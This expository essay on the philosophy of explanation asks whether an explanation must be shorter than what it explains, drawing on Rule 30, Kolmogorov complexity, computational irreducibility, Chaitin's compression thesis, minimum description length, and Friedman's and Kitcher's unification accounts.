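# Whether an explanation must be shorter than the behavior it explains

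## Explanation, length and irreducibility: the basic ideas

An explanation is an account of why something is the case or how it comes about. The thing being explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, may be a single event (a bridge collapsed), a regularity (metals expand when heated) or the whole behavior of a system. Much of the modern discussion starts from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who proposed in 1948 that to explain something is to derive a description of it from general laws and a statement of the starting conditions.

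Most people prefer short explanations to long ones, and some theorists treat brevity as a requirement for every explanation. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defended the thesis that comprehension is compression. The length requirement is the claim that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains. Its meaning depends on how length is measured. A small computer program from the 1980s shows why the choice of measure matters.

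### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white (1 or 0), that produces a new row at every step by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbors. These three cells can form eight patterns, so a list of eight bits, one per pattern, specifies the whole rule, and there are 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began to survey them in the early 1980s, and Rule 30 became his favorite.

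| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 30 in binary. The table is equivalent to the formula new cell = left XOR (center OR right), where OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is.

Start with a single black cell on a white background. The next row is 111. To get the row after that, apply the formula at five positions, from left to right:

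- 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1
- 0 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1
- 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0
- 1 XOR (1 OR 0) = 0
- 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1

The first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The center column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and never seems to settle into a regular pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,025,038 black cells (1s) and 499,974,962 white cells (0s) among the first billion, and reported that no statistical test had found a significant departure from randomness. For many years, Wolfram's company used a version of Rule 30 to generate random numbers for its software.

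Suppose someone asks why the cell in the millionth row of that column has the color it has. One answer is the rule plus the single black cell at the top, which together determine every cell in the pattern. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account this answer is complete, because the color follows from a law and a starting condition. Many people agree. Others find it nearly worthless, because the only known way to get from the rule to the cell is to carry out the whole calculation, and they think doing so shows that the cell is black without explaining why it isn't white. The two groups agree on the facts but focus on different quantities, the length of the description and the amount of computation, each of which has its own theory.

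### Size: Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts, on a fixed universal computer (one that can imitate any other). Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a program can print with a loop and the number 10,000, itself about 14 bits long. The first *n* binary digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also small. One fixed program generates them for any *n*, so only the number *n* adds to the length of the description, and writing it takes about log *n* bits.

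Like the digits of π, Rule 30's center column can be generated by a short program. To print the first million cells, the program needs instructions for running a cellular automaton, the eight bits of the rule, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. Printing more cells requires changing only that number.

The figure of eight bits is a little flattering, since it presupposes a machine that already knows how to run cellular automata. On another machine the description would be longer, and it might seem that complexity depends on whoever chose the computer. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal programming languages there is a constant *C* such that, for every string *x*,

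|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages and *C* does not depend on *x*. The proof takes a few lines. In the first language, write a compiler, a program that translates programs from the second. Put the compiler in front of the shortest second-language program for *x*, and the result is a first-language program for *x*. So K₁ exceeds K₂ by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction.

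The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that stating the complexity of one particular string is not very meaningful on its own. The length requirement has the same weakness. Its meaning is definite for large bodies of data, or once people have agreed on a language, but much less so for a single short fact.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, as a counting argument proves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. A program that is shorter than such a string by ten bits or more has at most *n* − 10 bits, and there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs that short. Each program prints at most one string, so the share of strings that have such a program is below 2ⁿ⁻⁹/2ⁿ, or 1 in 512. For 20-bit strings, there are at most 2,047 such programs and 1,048,576 strings. The argument doesn't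 depend on the programming language, so the bound holds for every language.

A string is incompressible when it has no description much shorter than itself. A long run of coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but there is no general way to recognize such strings, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary input. A compressor such as gzip gives only an upper limit, and the true value may be far lower. For example, someone who saw only the center column of Rule 30 and ran every standard test on it would have no reason to suspect that a tiny program produced it.

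### Time: computational irreducibility

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs, which is the subject of Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when nobody can predict its behavior without going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. The underlying rules can still be very simple. Wolfram suspects that they often are, and attributes the difficulty to the work of deducing their consequences.

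Rule 150, a close relative of Rule 30, has a shortcut. With left, center and right written as *p*, *q* and *r*, Rule 30 computes the remainder of *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* after division by 2, and Rule 150 computes the remainder of *p* + *q* + *r*. In the column beside the center of Rule 150's pattern, the color of any cell can be found without running the rule. If the rows are numbered from one, the cell is black when its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. One million has 20 binary digits and ends in six zeros, so the cell in the millionth row is white. Running the rule to row *n* takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, which is about a trillion here. Nobody has found a formula for Rule 30, with its one extra term, so the obvious method is still to run the trillion updates.

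Irreducibility and incompressibility come apart in both directions.

| | Has a short program | Has a fast route to the *n*th cell |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, column beside the center | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 30, center column | Yes | None known |
| A long record of coin tosses | Almost certainly not | Yes, look it up in the record |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, considered and rejected defining irreducibility through Kolmogorov complexity. Their counterexample is an automaton that adds one black cell to each end of a black bar at every step. The complexity of its *n*th row grows roughly as the complexity of the number *n* does, which would satisfy the proposed definition, even though anyone can write down the row at once. Their more fundamental objection is that incompressibility is a property of one object, while irreducibility concerns a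 whole process and a program that must work for every *n*. The program must be general because, for any single output, the fastest program simply prints a stored answer.

Storing answers saves time but takes up space, so there is a trade-off between size and time. Sunehag (2026) states this trade-off precisely in *From Grind to Grasp*: producing an output with less work than its shortest programs need requires a longer description, sometimes a far longer one.

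Wolfram's first definition also had a flaw. If "irreducible" means that any calculation must pass through every earlier state, then a program could get around the definition by computing slightly altered copies of those states and correcting the difference at the end. It would count as a shortcut but save no work. Zwirn and Delahaye gave a formal definition that allows for near copies, and proved that when a process meets it, no computation of the *n*th state can be faster than the simulation.

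Whether Rule 30 meets any such definition is a conjecture. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for three questions about the center column:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the *n*th cell take at least about *n* steps?

The last question bears on irreducibility, but its threshold is lower than full irreducibility would suggest, since a direct run takes about *n*² updates. Wolfram expects that the number can be brought somewhat below *n*² but strongly suspects that it can't be brought below *n*.

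All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an independent website that follows the problem. There are partial results on the first. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column becomes constant when the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. This rules out a repeating block of length one, and length two is the next open case.

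The evidence on the third question is thinner. A machine with four internal states can carry out the Rule 150 shortcut while reading the row number's binary digits from right to left. A calculation in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to generate Rule 30's center column. This rules out smaller machines of that type, but no other kind of shortcut.

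Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, as two of Wolfram's examples show. A cellular automaton can generate the powers of 3 in base 6 row by row, producing a pattern that looks complex, but repeated squaring reaches the *n*th power in about log *n* multiplications. Until the 1990s, people assumed that computing the *n*th digit of π required computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this, though his method still takes at least about *n* steps.

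The terms "irreducible" and "incompressible" are used inconsistently in this field. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" when no smaller program in the same language gives the same output, and he describes elegant programs as "computationally irreducible". His reasoning concerns only size, not running time. If a much shorter program could print the elegant one, then that shorter program plus a fixed routine for running its result would be a smaller way to get the same output, which contradicts the definition. The philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman do the reverse, using computational "incompressibility" for what Wolfram calls irreducibility, as Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) notes in *Setting the Demons Loose*. Using "incompressible" only for size and "computationally irreducible" only for time avoids the confusion.

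### Three senses of length

The length of an explanation can mean the size of its text (the laws and starting conditions, counted in bits), the number of steps in deriving the behavior from that text, or the effort a human reader has to spend. Chaitin uses the size of the text and deliberately ignores running time, because he thinks the complexity of ideas matters more. The text for Rule 30 is tiny, but as far as anyone knows, deriving its behavior takes a huge number of steps.

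A recent proof has short premises and a settled conclusion, but for now the steps between them are too long for any person to follow. Essentially all the axioms of traditional mathematics fit on two pages of Wolfram's book. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, who had worked with the company's AI model, Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge dismissed it as unreadable. A much shorter proof may exist, since 17 million lines is only the length of the one found. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community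 reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone will ever understand the result.

Human effort is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on the reader. A chess novice may calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately. Sunehag suggests one precise measure of the complexity an observer experiences, the length of the shortest description from which the output follows within a limited amount of work. On this measure, Rule 30 is not simple for someone working by hand for an afternoon, even though its rule fits in eight bits. The measure also depends on what the person has already learned. A proof improves human grasp, in Sunehag's sense, when readers take from it ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. The amount of computation behind the proof does not determine whether they can.

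## The view that to understand is to compress

The case for judging explanations by their length is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz considered spots made at random on a sheet of paper with a pen. Some equation always describes a curve through all the spots, so finding one is no evidence of a law. Leibniz therefore held that the spots obey a law if a simple equation fits them, and pass for irregular if only extremely complex ones do.

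A complicated law can fit data without compressing it. A polynomial can be drawn through any 100 points at different horizontal positions, but it generally needs 100 coefficients, one for each point's height. Writing down those coefficients just copies the data into another notation. A straight line needs only two coefficients, but very few sets of 100 points lie on one.

The mathematician Hermann Weyl took up the argument in 1932. He argued that saying strict laws govern nature means nothing unless one adds that the laws are mathematically simple. He also saw that this addition makes the meaning of "law of nature" depend on the distinction between simple and complicated functions. Mathematicians keep shifting that distinction, and Weyl had no good way to measure simplicity.

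Chaitin thinks the theory of program size supplies the missing measure. A scientific theory is a program and the facts are its output. Both are strings of bits, so we can compare their lengths. Leibniz's point then becomes almost trivial. For any finite set of facts, there is a program of about the same length that simply prints them, and a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than that program. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) also treats the degree of compression as a measure of understanding. He says people understood things before computers existed but couldn't measure how well they understood them.

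The step from Leibniz to Chaitin is larger than it looks, because Leibniz's argument is about rules that people choose because they fit the data. Some such rule is always available, so a long one is no evidence of order. But a witness who watched the pen could report what caused each spot: here the writer sneezed, there the nib caught on the paper. That report might be longer than a list of the spots' positions, but the witness didn't choose it for its fit, and Leibniz's argument doesn't show that it is empty. The argument establishes that lawfulness requires compression, and most of the disputes below depend on the separate claim that explanation does too.

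### Why running time doesn't count

Chaitin's model doesn't limit how long the program may run, partly because simple laws don't always give quick predictions. He attributes much of the world's apparent complexity to the long chain of deduction between the basic laws and everyday experience. Albert Einstein similarly observed in the 1930s that as the fundamental concepts of physics become fewer and simpler, the reasoning that connects them to observation gets longer and harder. A penalty for running time would count against this kind of progress. Chaitin also gives a mathematical reason, which is that including running time would destroy a simple and elegant theory.

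Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, defends Chaitin's slogan but also wants models to be fast. Astronomers value the equations of planetary motion partly because solving them is faster than waiting two years to see where a planet ends up. The short program for Rule 30 is an excellent model of its center column by Chaitin's standard, but a poor one by the standard of speed, because it offers no known shortcut for computing the column.

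### Why nobody can be sure of having the shortest theory

If shorter theories are better, the best theory of a set of facts is the smallest program that prints them, called an elegant program. *The Halting Probability Omega* (Chaitin, 2006) gives Chaitin's short proof that nobody can establish that a program beyond a certain size is elegant.

It concerns formal axiomatic theories, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deducing theorems from them. A computer can list the theorems of such a theory one after another. The complexity of the theory, *N*, is the size in bits of the smallest program that does this. Assume that the theory proves only true statements, and build a program *P* that works as follows:

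1. *P* uses the *N*-bit program to list the theorems.
2. It throws away every theorem that is not of the form "program *E* is elegant".
3. For each theorem that remains, it compares the size of *E* with its own size.
4. As soon as it finds an *E* larger than itself, it runs *E* and prints whatever *E* prints.

If *P* reached the last step, it would produce the same output as *E* while being smaller than *E*. Then *E* would not be elegant, and the theory would have proved something false, which contradicts the assumption. So *P* never reaches the last step, and the theory contains no proof that any program larger than *P* is elegant.

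The size of *P* is *N* + *c*, where *c* is the length of the fixed instructions added to the *N*-bit program. If *N* were 10,000 and *c* were 1,000, mathematicians working in that theory could never prove that a program longer than 11,000 bits is elegant. Every output has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many elegant programs, and all but a finite number are longer than the bound. Adding axioms raises *N* and so raises the bound, but no finite set of axioms removes it.

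The astrophysicist John Barrow concluded that even if physicists had the most compact possible theory of everything, they could not prove that no simpler one exists. But Chaitin concedes that his methods work best for objects of high complexity, and the programs that Wolfram studies are tiny, so it may well be possible to prove that one of them is minimal.

The theorem also does not undermine the length requirement itself. One can check that a theory meets it by running the program, confirming that it prints the data and comparing the two lengths. The only difficulty is that someone who has found no short explanation of a large body of data generally cannot prove that none exists.

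### What a rule explains and what it leaves over

Chaitin's ideal theory reproduces the facts exactly, including the accidental details. Working scientists usually want to separate the pattern from the accidents, and they can do so with a two-part description, made up of a general rule and the data that the rule leaves open. The length of the description is the sum of the lengths of both parts. Under the minimum description length principle, developed by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, the best rule is the one that minimizes this total. The closely related minimum message length principle dates to work by Wallace and Boulton in the late 1960s, according to *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022).

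If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads, writing out the sequence takes 1,000 bits, one per toss. A rule that assigns probabilities to the outcomes makes a shorter code possible, because common outcomes can then have shorter codes than rare ones. In an efficient code, an outcome of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits on average. If heads has probability 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail 3.322. The 900 heads then take about 137 bits and the 100 tails about 332, for a total of 469. Stating the probability to one decimal place takes another four bits, enough to pick one of the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9.

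| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for what it leaves open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads has probability 0.5 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Heads has probability 0.8 | 4 | 522 | 526 |
| Heads has probability 0.9 | 4 | 469 | 473 |
| The exact sequence, written out | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The third rule gives by far the shortest description, but the saving depends on encoding the leftover data well. Recording the position of each tail separately would take ten bits per position, or 1,000 bits for the 100 tails, and would save nothing.

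Four bits are enough to explain why most tosses came up heads and to predict that the next thousand will look much the same. The other 469 bits record which tosses came up tails, which the rule doesn't help explain. If asked why toss 417 was a tail, someone using the rule can only answer that one toss in ten is. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, the Kolmogorov complexity of a long run of tosses of a coin with this bias is almost certainly close to 0.469 bits per toss, so there is almost never a much shorter program that produces the run.

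They also describe a way to measure how much of a description is pattern. They take the simplest rule whose two-part description is no longer than the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The size of that rule is the amount of meaningful information in the data, and the rest is noise. In the coin example, the meaningful part is a few bits long.

A physicist might object that the tails aren't noise, because anyone with a record of the speed, spin and height of every toss could use mechanics to calculate each result. That record would need far more than one bit per toss, so it would be longer than the sequence it was supposed to explain. Many people would say that the physicist has explained every toss, but under the length requirement as Chaitin states it, the physicist has explained nothing about the sequence.

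### Wilkenfeld: understanding as a comparison between people

Chaitin's model is about programs and data, but the most developed philosophical version of the thesis starts from people. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) begins with a logic class. Students who have just crammed for an exam may recite more facts about logic than their teacher can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorized. The teacher still understands the subject better, because he can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts, rules and rules of thumb. One of Wilkenfeld's fellow graduate students memorized a whole proof, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle.

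Wilkenfeld generalizes from such cases to a definition. In a given context, one person understands an object better than another person does to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more minimal representation. He measures minimality by two-part description length. The representation is paired with a mental process for unpacking it. The context determines what kind of information counts as useful (information about the fonts in a logic textbook does not), and the person must also have some sense of which information is relevant.

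This view requires less of a compressed description than Chaitin's thesis, in which a program must print all the facts. A person who understands supply and demand needs only to be able to work out what matters, such as what will probably happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast.

One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that his account needed only usefulness and could drop compression. He answers that understanding is generative, because people who understand something apply what they already have to new cases. It would be odd to rate someone who can derive one new consequence of a mathematical theory as highly as someone who can construct whole new proofs. He argues that once the ratio between what people store and what they can produce matters, compression matters too. He acknowledges that his view is related to those of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, for whom explaining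 is unifying, but his account is based on mental representations, while theirs are based on arguments.

Wilkenfeld also uses the account to argue against the idea that understanding an event is knowing its causes. Knowing causes is not always enough. The gravity of Mars affects someone typing a paper, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand the typing. Knowing causes is not always necessary either, since mathematicians understand theorems, which have no causes. Even with events, he argues, a large part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand can be grasping its role in starting the First World War, which is an effect. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who the archduke was, but he correctly inferred from this role that the victim was important and the killers were foreign.

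The mathematical cases are strong. The assassination case is weaker, since a person can grasp what an event led to without knowing why it happened. Wilkenfeld more or less grants this. He is willing to accept that every answer to why an event occurred must mention causes, and replies that asking "why" then only restricts which information is wanted. This reply preserves his theory of understanding, but it also leaves causal theories of explanation intact.

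Wilkenfeld considers a harder case. His six-year-old daughter understands why he was late home from work when he tells her that a meeting ran long. She has one fact about one event and can't infer anything more from it. Wilkenfeld replies that his account only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife, who has sat through such meetings herself, can work out what might have made this one drag on and how he probably felt, so she understands his lateness better than their daughter does. That seems right, but he also allows that the daughter may have some understanding, with almost no compression. On this version of the view, more compression means more understanding, but an explanation that compresses nothing can still explain a little, whereas Chaitin claimed that it explains nothing.

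The comparative version has its own problem with measurement errors. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial fits them much more closely, but mostly by following the errors, which statisticians call overfitting. Recording that polynomial may take less space than recording the quadratic plus its exact error at all 22 points. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only these 22 points, which many readers will find hard to accept. For anyone who cares about how the points fit into the wider world, the quadratic is better because it predicts new ones.

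### Zip files and rigged languages

Zip files are an awkward example for the compression view. On Chaitin's model, a zip file together with the program that unpacks it is a theory of the text inside. The file is shorter than the text, but nobody learns anything about the text's subject by creating it.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a version of the compression view against this objection. It gives the example of a stenographer who copies the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into shorthand. The stenographer need not understand anything about planets, but can save space only by noticing and exploiting patterns in Brahe's records, and so understands something about the records. Johannes Kepler's laws compress the same observations by capturing regularities in how the planets move. The paper concludes that the fact that someone has compressed the observations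 doesn't settle what they have understood.

This reply is fair, but it concedes that a count of bits can't fully measure what someone understands about the planets if two descriptions can both shorten the same data and give understanding of different things. A defender can point out that Kepler's laws give positions for nights on which Brahe made no observations, while a zip file of the catalog gives none. Wilkenfeld also replies that his account concerns people. Hardly anyone could use a pattern in strings of symbols to reconstruct a proof, so he thinks that the kinds of compression people can use nearly always bring understanding.

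Another old worry is that the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits how much description lengths can differ between two languages, but the limit can be large. In a language where a single symbol means "print Brahe's catalog", the catalog has an explanation one symbol long. The theorem still holds, since a translator from that language into an ordinary one must contain the catalog, but this doesn't help someone who has only the catalog to explain. The obvious safeguard is to fix the language before looking at the data. Wilkenfeld adds that the choice matters little when the language is expressive and the data are rich. The coin example shows why the data have to be rich. For ten tosses with nine heads, the two-part description takes about 8.7 bits and the plain record takes ten, so a slightly less convenient language would erase the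 difference.

Chaitin calls the choice of language an important hidden assumption of his theory, and a debatable one. He also admits that a fixed language is a fantasy. Programming languages change, people invent new concepts, and the length of a theory changes with them. Weyl's worry about a shifting line between the simple and the complicated therefore remains, though switching languages changes a theory's length by no more than the length of a program that translates between them.

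### Do laws compress real data?

The philosopher James McAllister raised a different objection in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003). He argued that sets of empirical data are incompressible, so the laws of nature can't be compressions of them. Every measurement depends partly on perturbations such as friction, dirt, vibration and changes in temperature, and no pattern covers them all. In his account, laws pick out patterns that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise.

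McAllister's best evidence comes from the history of physics. In 1884 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It agreed with the measurements to within one part in 40,000 but did not reproduce them exactly, and Balmer later used it to correct them. McAllister found that Kepler's first law and Max Planck's law of radiation also did not fit their data exactly.

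Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005. Their main point, quoted in Wheeler's *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019), is that dozens if not hundreds of published papers use minimum message length to compress empirical data on subjects from protein structure to wildfires. They wrote that each of these papers is a counterexample to McAllister. In each case the method finds a curve close to the data and records how far each point lies from it. The deviations are small numbers, so they take less space than the original measurements.

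In a reply the same year, which Wheeler also reports, McAllister argued that this was not the right kind of compression. The list of deviations has as many entries as the original data, so if the universe contains infinite data, the list is infinite too and nothing has become shorter. Wheeler answers that nobody has shown the universe to be infinite. A better answer is that even endless data can have a shorter description per observation. Describing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes about 0.47 bits per toss, however many tosses there are. After any large number of tosses, the two-part description is less than half as long as the plain record.

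Raw data also fail a simple test of randomness, as McAllister himself noted. Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of physical measurements begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. A code that exploits this saves about 0.3 bits per number compared with one that treats all nine leading digits as equally likely. McAllister suspects that the pattern is a side effect of the units scientists use, but his claim was about uncorrected data.

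McAllister's critics are right that many sets of raw data are compressible, contrary to his claim. He was right, however, that the law alone does not reproduce the data, and this matters for the length requirement. Balmer's formula compresses the data very well when the deviations are counted along with the formula, but the length of the formula alone leaves out most of the total.

McAllister has since changed his argument. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) accepts that a formula plus a record of discrepancies is typically shorter than the plain data when the formula captures much of their variation. But he now denies that a shorter description shows which patterns correspond to something in the world. Suppose a real cause produces a pattern in an experiment, and that pattern gives the shortest description of the results. If the other causes at work change in certain ways, the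 results will be so noisy that an unrelated pattern compresses them better. The first cause still operates as before, but a scientist who judged patterns by how well they compress the data would now dismiss its pattern as unreal.

The Earth's rotation makes the mean sea surface about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, and an ellipsoid describes this difference with very few numbers. The sea is also about 0.2 meters higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. This second difference accounts for almost none of the variation in a global data set, but oceanographers still want to know what causes it.

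A defender of compression can include both the ellipsoid and the difference at Panama in a two-part description, provided that each saves more bits than it takes to state. With many precise measurements, even a small, steady difference will meet this condition. The defender has a weaker reply to the rearranged experiment. One could pool it with other experiments in which the same cause is easier to see, but such data may not turn up. In any single data set, the bits that a pattern saves depend on how much else is varying, which has nothing to do with how well anyone understands the pattern's cause.

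### Short laws with long starting conditions

The physicists Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, locate the incompressible part more exactly. They separate the law from a system's starting conditions and use a simple chaotic system to show how each contributes. The system takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step moves the point one place to the right and deletes the digit in front of it, so 0.1101000… becomes 0.101000… and then 0.01000….

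The law fits on one line, but each further step of prediction requires another digit of the starting number. Predicting the state 1,000 steps ahead to ten binary digits requires the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting number. Per Martin-Löf proved that almost all starting numbers have incompressible digits, and these digits are the source of the irregularity in the system's behavior.

How much the law shortens a record depends on what the observer writes down. If the observer writes down ten digits at each of 1,001 successive steps, starting with the initial value, the record is 10,010 digits long, and the law plus 1,010 digits reproduces all of it. If the observer writes down only the first digit at each step, the record is as irregular as a series of coin tosses, and the law doesn't shorten it at all. If explanatory worth were measured by compression, the same law would explain the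 first record very well and the second not at all.

Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that laws are more than compressions of data. Their main example is turbulence. The equations for fluid flow fit on one line, but a full description of a strongly turbulent flow requires so many numbers that no experimenter could measure its starting state, and small errors grow quickly, so nobody can use the equations to reproduce a long, detailed record of such a flow. Physicists trust the equations anyway because they give correct short-term predictions, correct long-term averages and the right statistical patterns.

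### Exact records and statistical descriptions

The turbulence example suggests that Chaitin requires the wrong thing of a theory. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this objection in The Bactra Review, in his review of Gary Flake's *The Computational Beauty of Nature*. Shalizi argued that Chaitin's class of acceptable descriptions is too narrow because it includes only those that reproduce the exact sequence. Kolmogorov's measure is highest for sequences of independent random events, yet the statistics of such sequences are very easy to describe. "A fair coin, tossed a million times" is a short description of a million bits. Since scientists have to work with statistics anyway, Shalizi thinks they lose little by giving up the exact sequence.

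The objection applies to a theory that must reproduce every fact. It is much weaker against a two-part description, which already contains a statistical rule and records the accidental details separately. Shalizi's proposal amounts to dropping the second part. In the coin example, that means keeping the four bits that give heads a probability of 0.9 and discarding the 469 that record which tosses came up tails.

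Wheeler defends a similar approach to the laws of nature, borrowing a distinction from computer science. Lossless compression preserves every detail of the original, while lossy compression drops some detail to make the description much shorter. According to the familiar law of the pendulum, the time of a swing depends only on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. This law is lossy because it ignores friction, air resistance and the width of the swing, and no real pendulum obeys it exactly. Wheeler holds that lossless laws also exist for the universe as a whole, but that scientists who see only a small part of it often do better with lossy ones.

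Once descriptions may leave out detail, however, people can no longer choose the best one by counting bits, because the shortest would say nothing at all. Someone has to decide which features of the data an explanation must preserve. For the pendulum, physicists chose to preserve the period and ignore the dust on the string.

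## The view that to explain is to unify

Chaitin's measure of compression can be applied to a single set of data, but unification theorists hold that nobody can judge an explanation in isolation, because explaining something means fitting it into the rest of what science accepts.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, gave the view its modern form. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From those laws physicists can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argued that if the theory did nothing else, it would only replace one brute fact with another. But physicists can also use the laws of mechanics to derive the rate at which gases diffuse, their capacity to store heat, the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies.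 Facts that people had to accept separately now follow from the same laws. Friedman held that the essence of scientific explanation is to reduce the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as ultimate. The remaining phenomena may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, as long as there are fewer of them.

Friedman then needed a way to count phenomena. Joining four laws with the word "and" turns four sentences into one but explains nothing. Logic alone can't rule this out, because any sentence is equivalent to a set of two, three or more logically independent sentences. Friedman therefore used evidence to decide what counts as a single law. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not sufficient for accepting the second. A sentence counts as a single law only if it can't be split into parts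 that are each acceptable independently of the whole. The four joined laws fail this test, since scientists could have good evidence for any one of them without good evidence for all four.

Philip Kitcher's *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976) gives a counterexample to Friedman's definition. The Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. But the laws rest on separate evidence, so their conjunction splits into parts and fails Friedman's test, and his definition implies that the conjunction explains nothing.

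In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober show that a stricter notion of derivation, which allows no idle premises, avoids this counterexample, but they also find a deeper fault in Friedman's definition. Two scientific communities could accept the same general law and the same two consequences of it, though one has tested each consequence separately and the other has evidence only for the general law. On Friedman's definition, the law explains the consequences in the first community but not in the second. Friedman wanted explanation to be objective, and it is hard to see why one law's power to explain another should depend on which experiments people ran.

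### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, published in 1989, builds these patterns from four components:

- A schematic sentence is a sentence in which dummy letters replace some of the non-logical terms, as in "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*".
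- Filling instructions say what may replace each letter. Here *A* must be a version of a gene and *P* a trait.
- A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences.
- A classification says which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

A schematic argument together with its filling instructions and classification is an argument pattern. Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, reproduces the pattern that Kitcher gave in 1981 for a single body in Newtonian mechanics:

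1. A force β acts on α.
2. α accelerates at γ.
3. Force = mass × acceleration.
4. So β equals the mass of α times γ.
5. δ = θ.

The letter α stands for a body, β for a formula giving the force on it, and γ for its acceleration in terms of its position. In the last line, δ is the body's position and θ is a formula that gives that position at any time. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, line 4 follows from them by substitution, and line 5 follows from line 4 by algebra and calculus. The pattern covers both a stone dropped from a height *h* and a weight on a spring, pulled a distance *A* from its resting point and let go.

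| Line | Falling stone | Weight on a spring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Force | −*mg* | −*kx* |
| 2. Acceleration | d²*y*/d*t*² | d²*x*/d*t*² |
| 3. Law | Force = mass × acceleration | Force = mass × acceleration |
| 4. Equation of motion | *m* d²*y*/d*t*² = −*mg* | *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx* |
| 5. Position at time *t* | *y* = *h* − ½*gt*² | *x* = *A* cos(*t*√(*k*/*m*)) |

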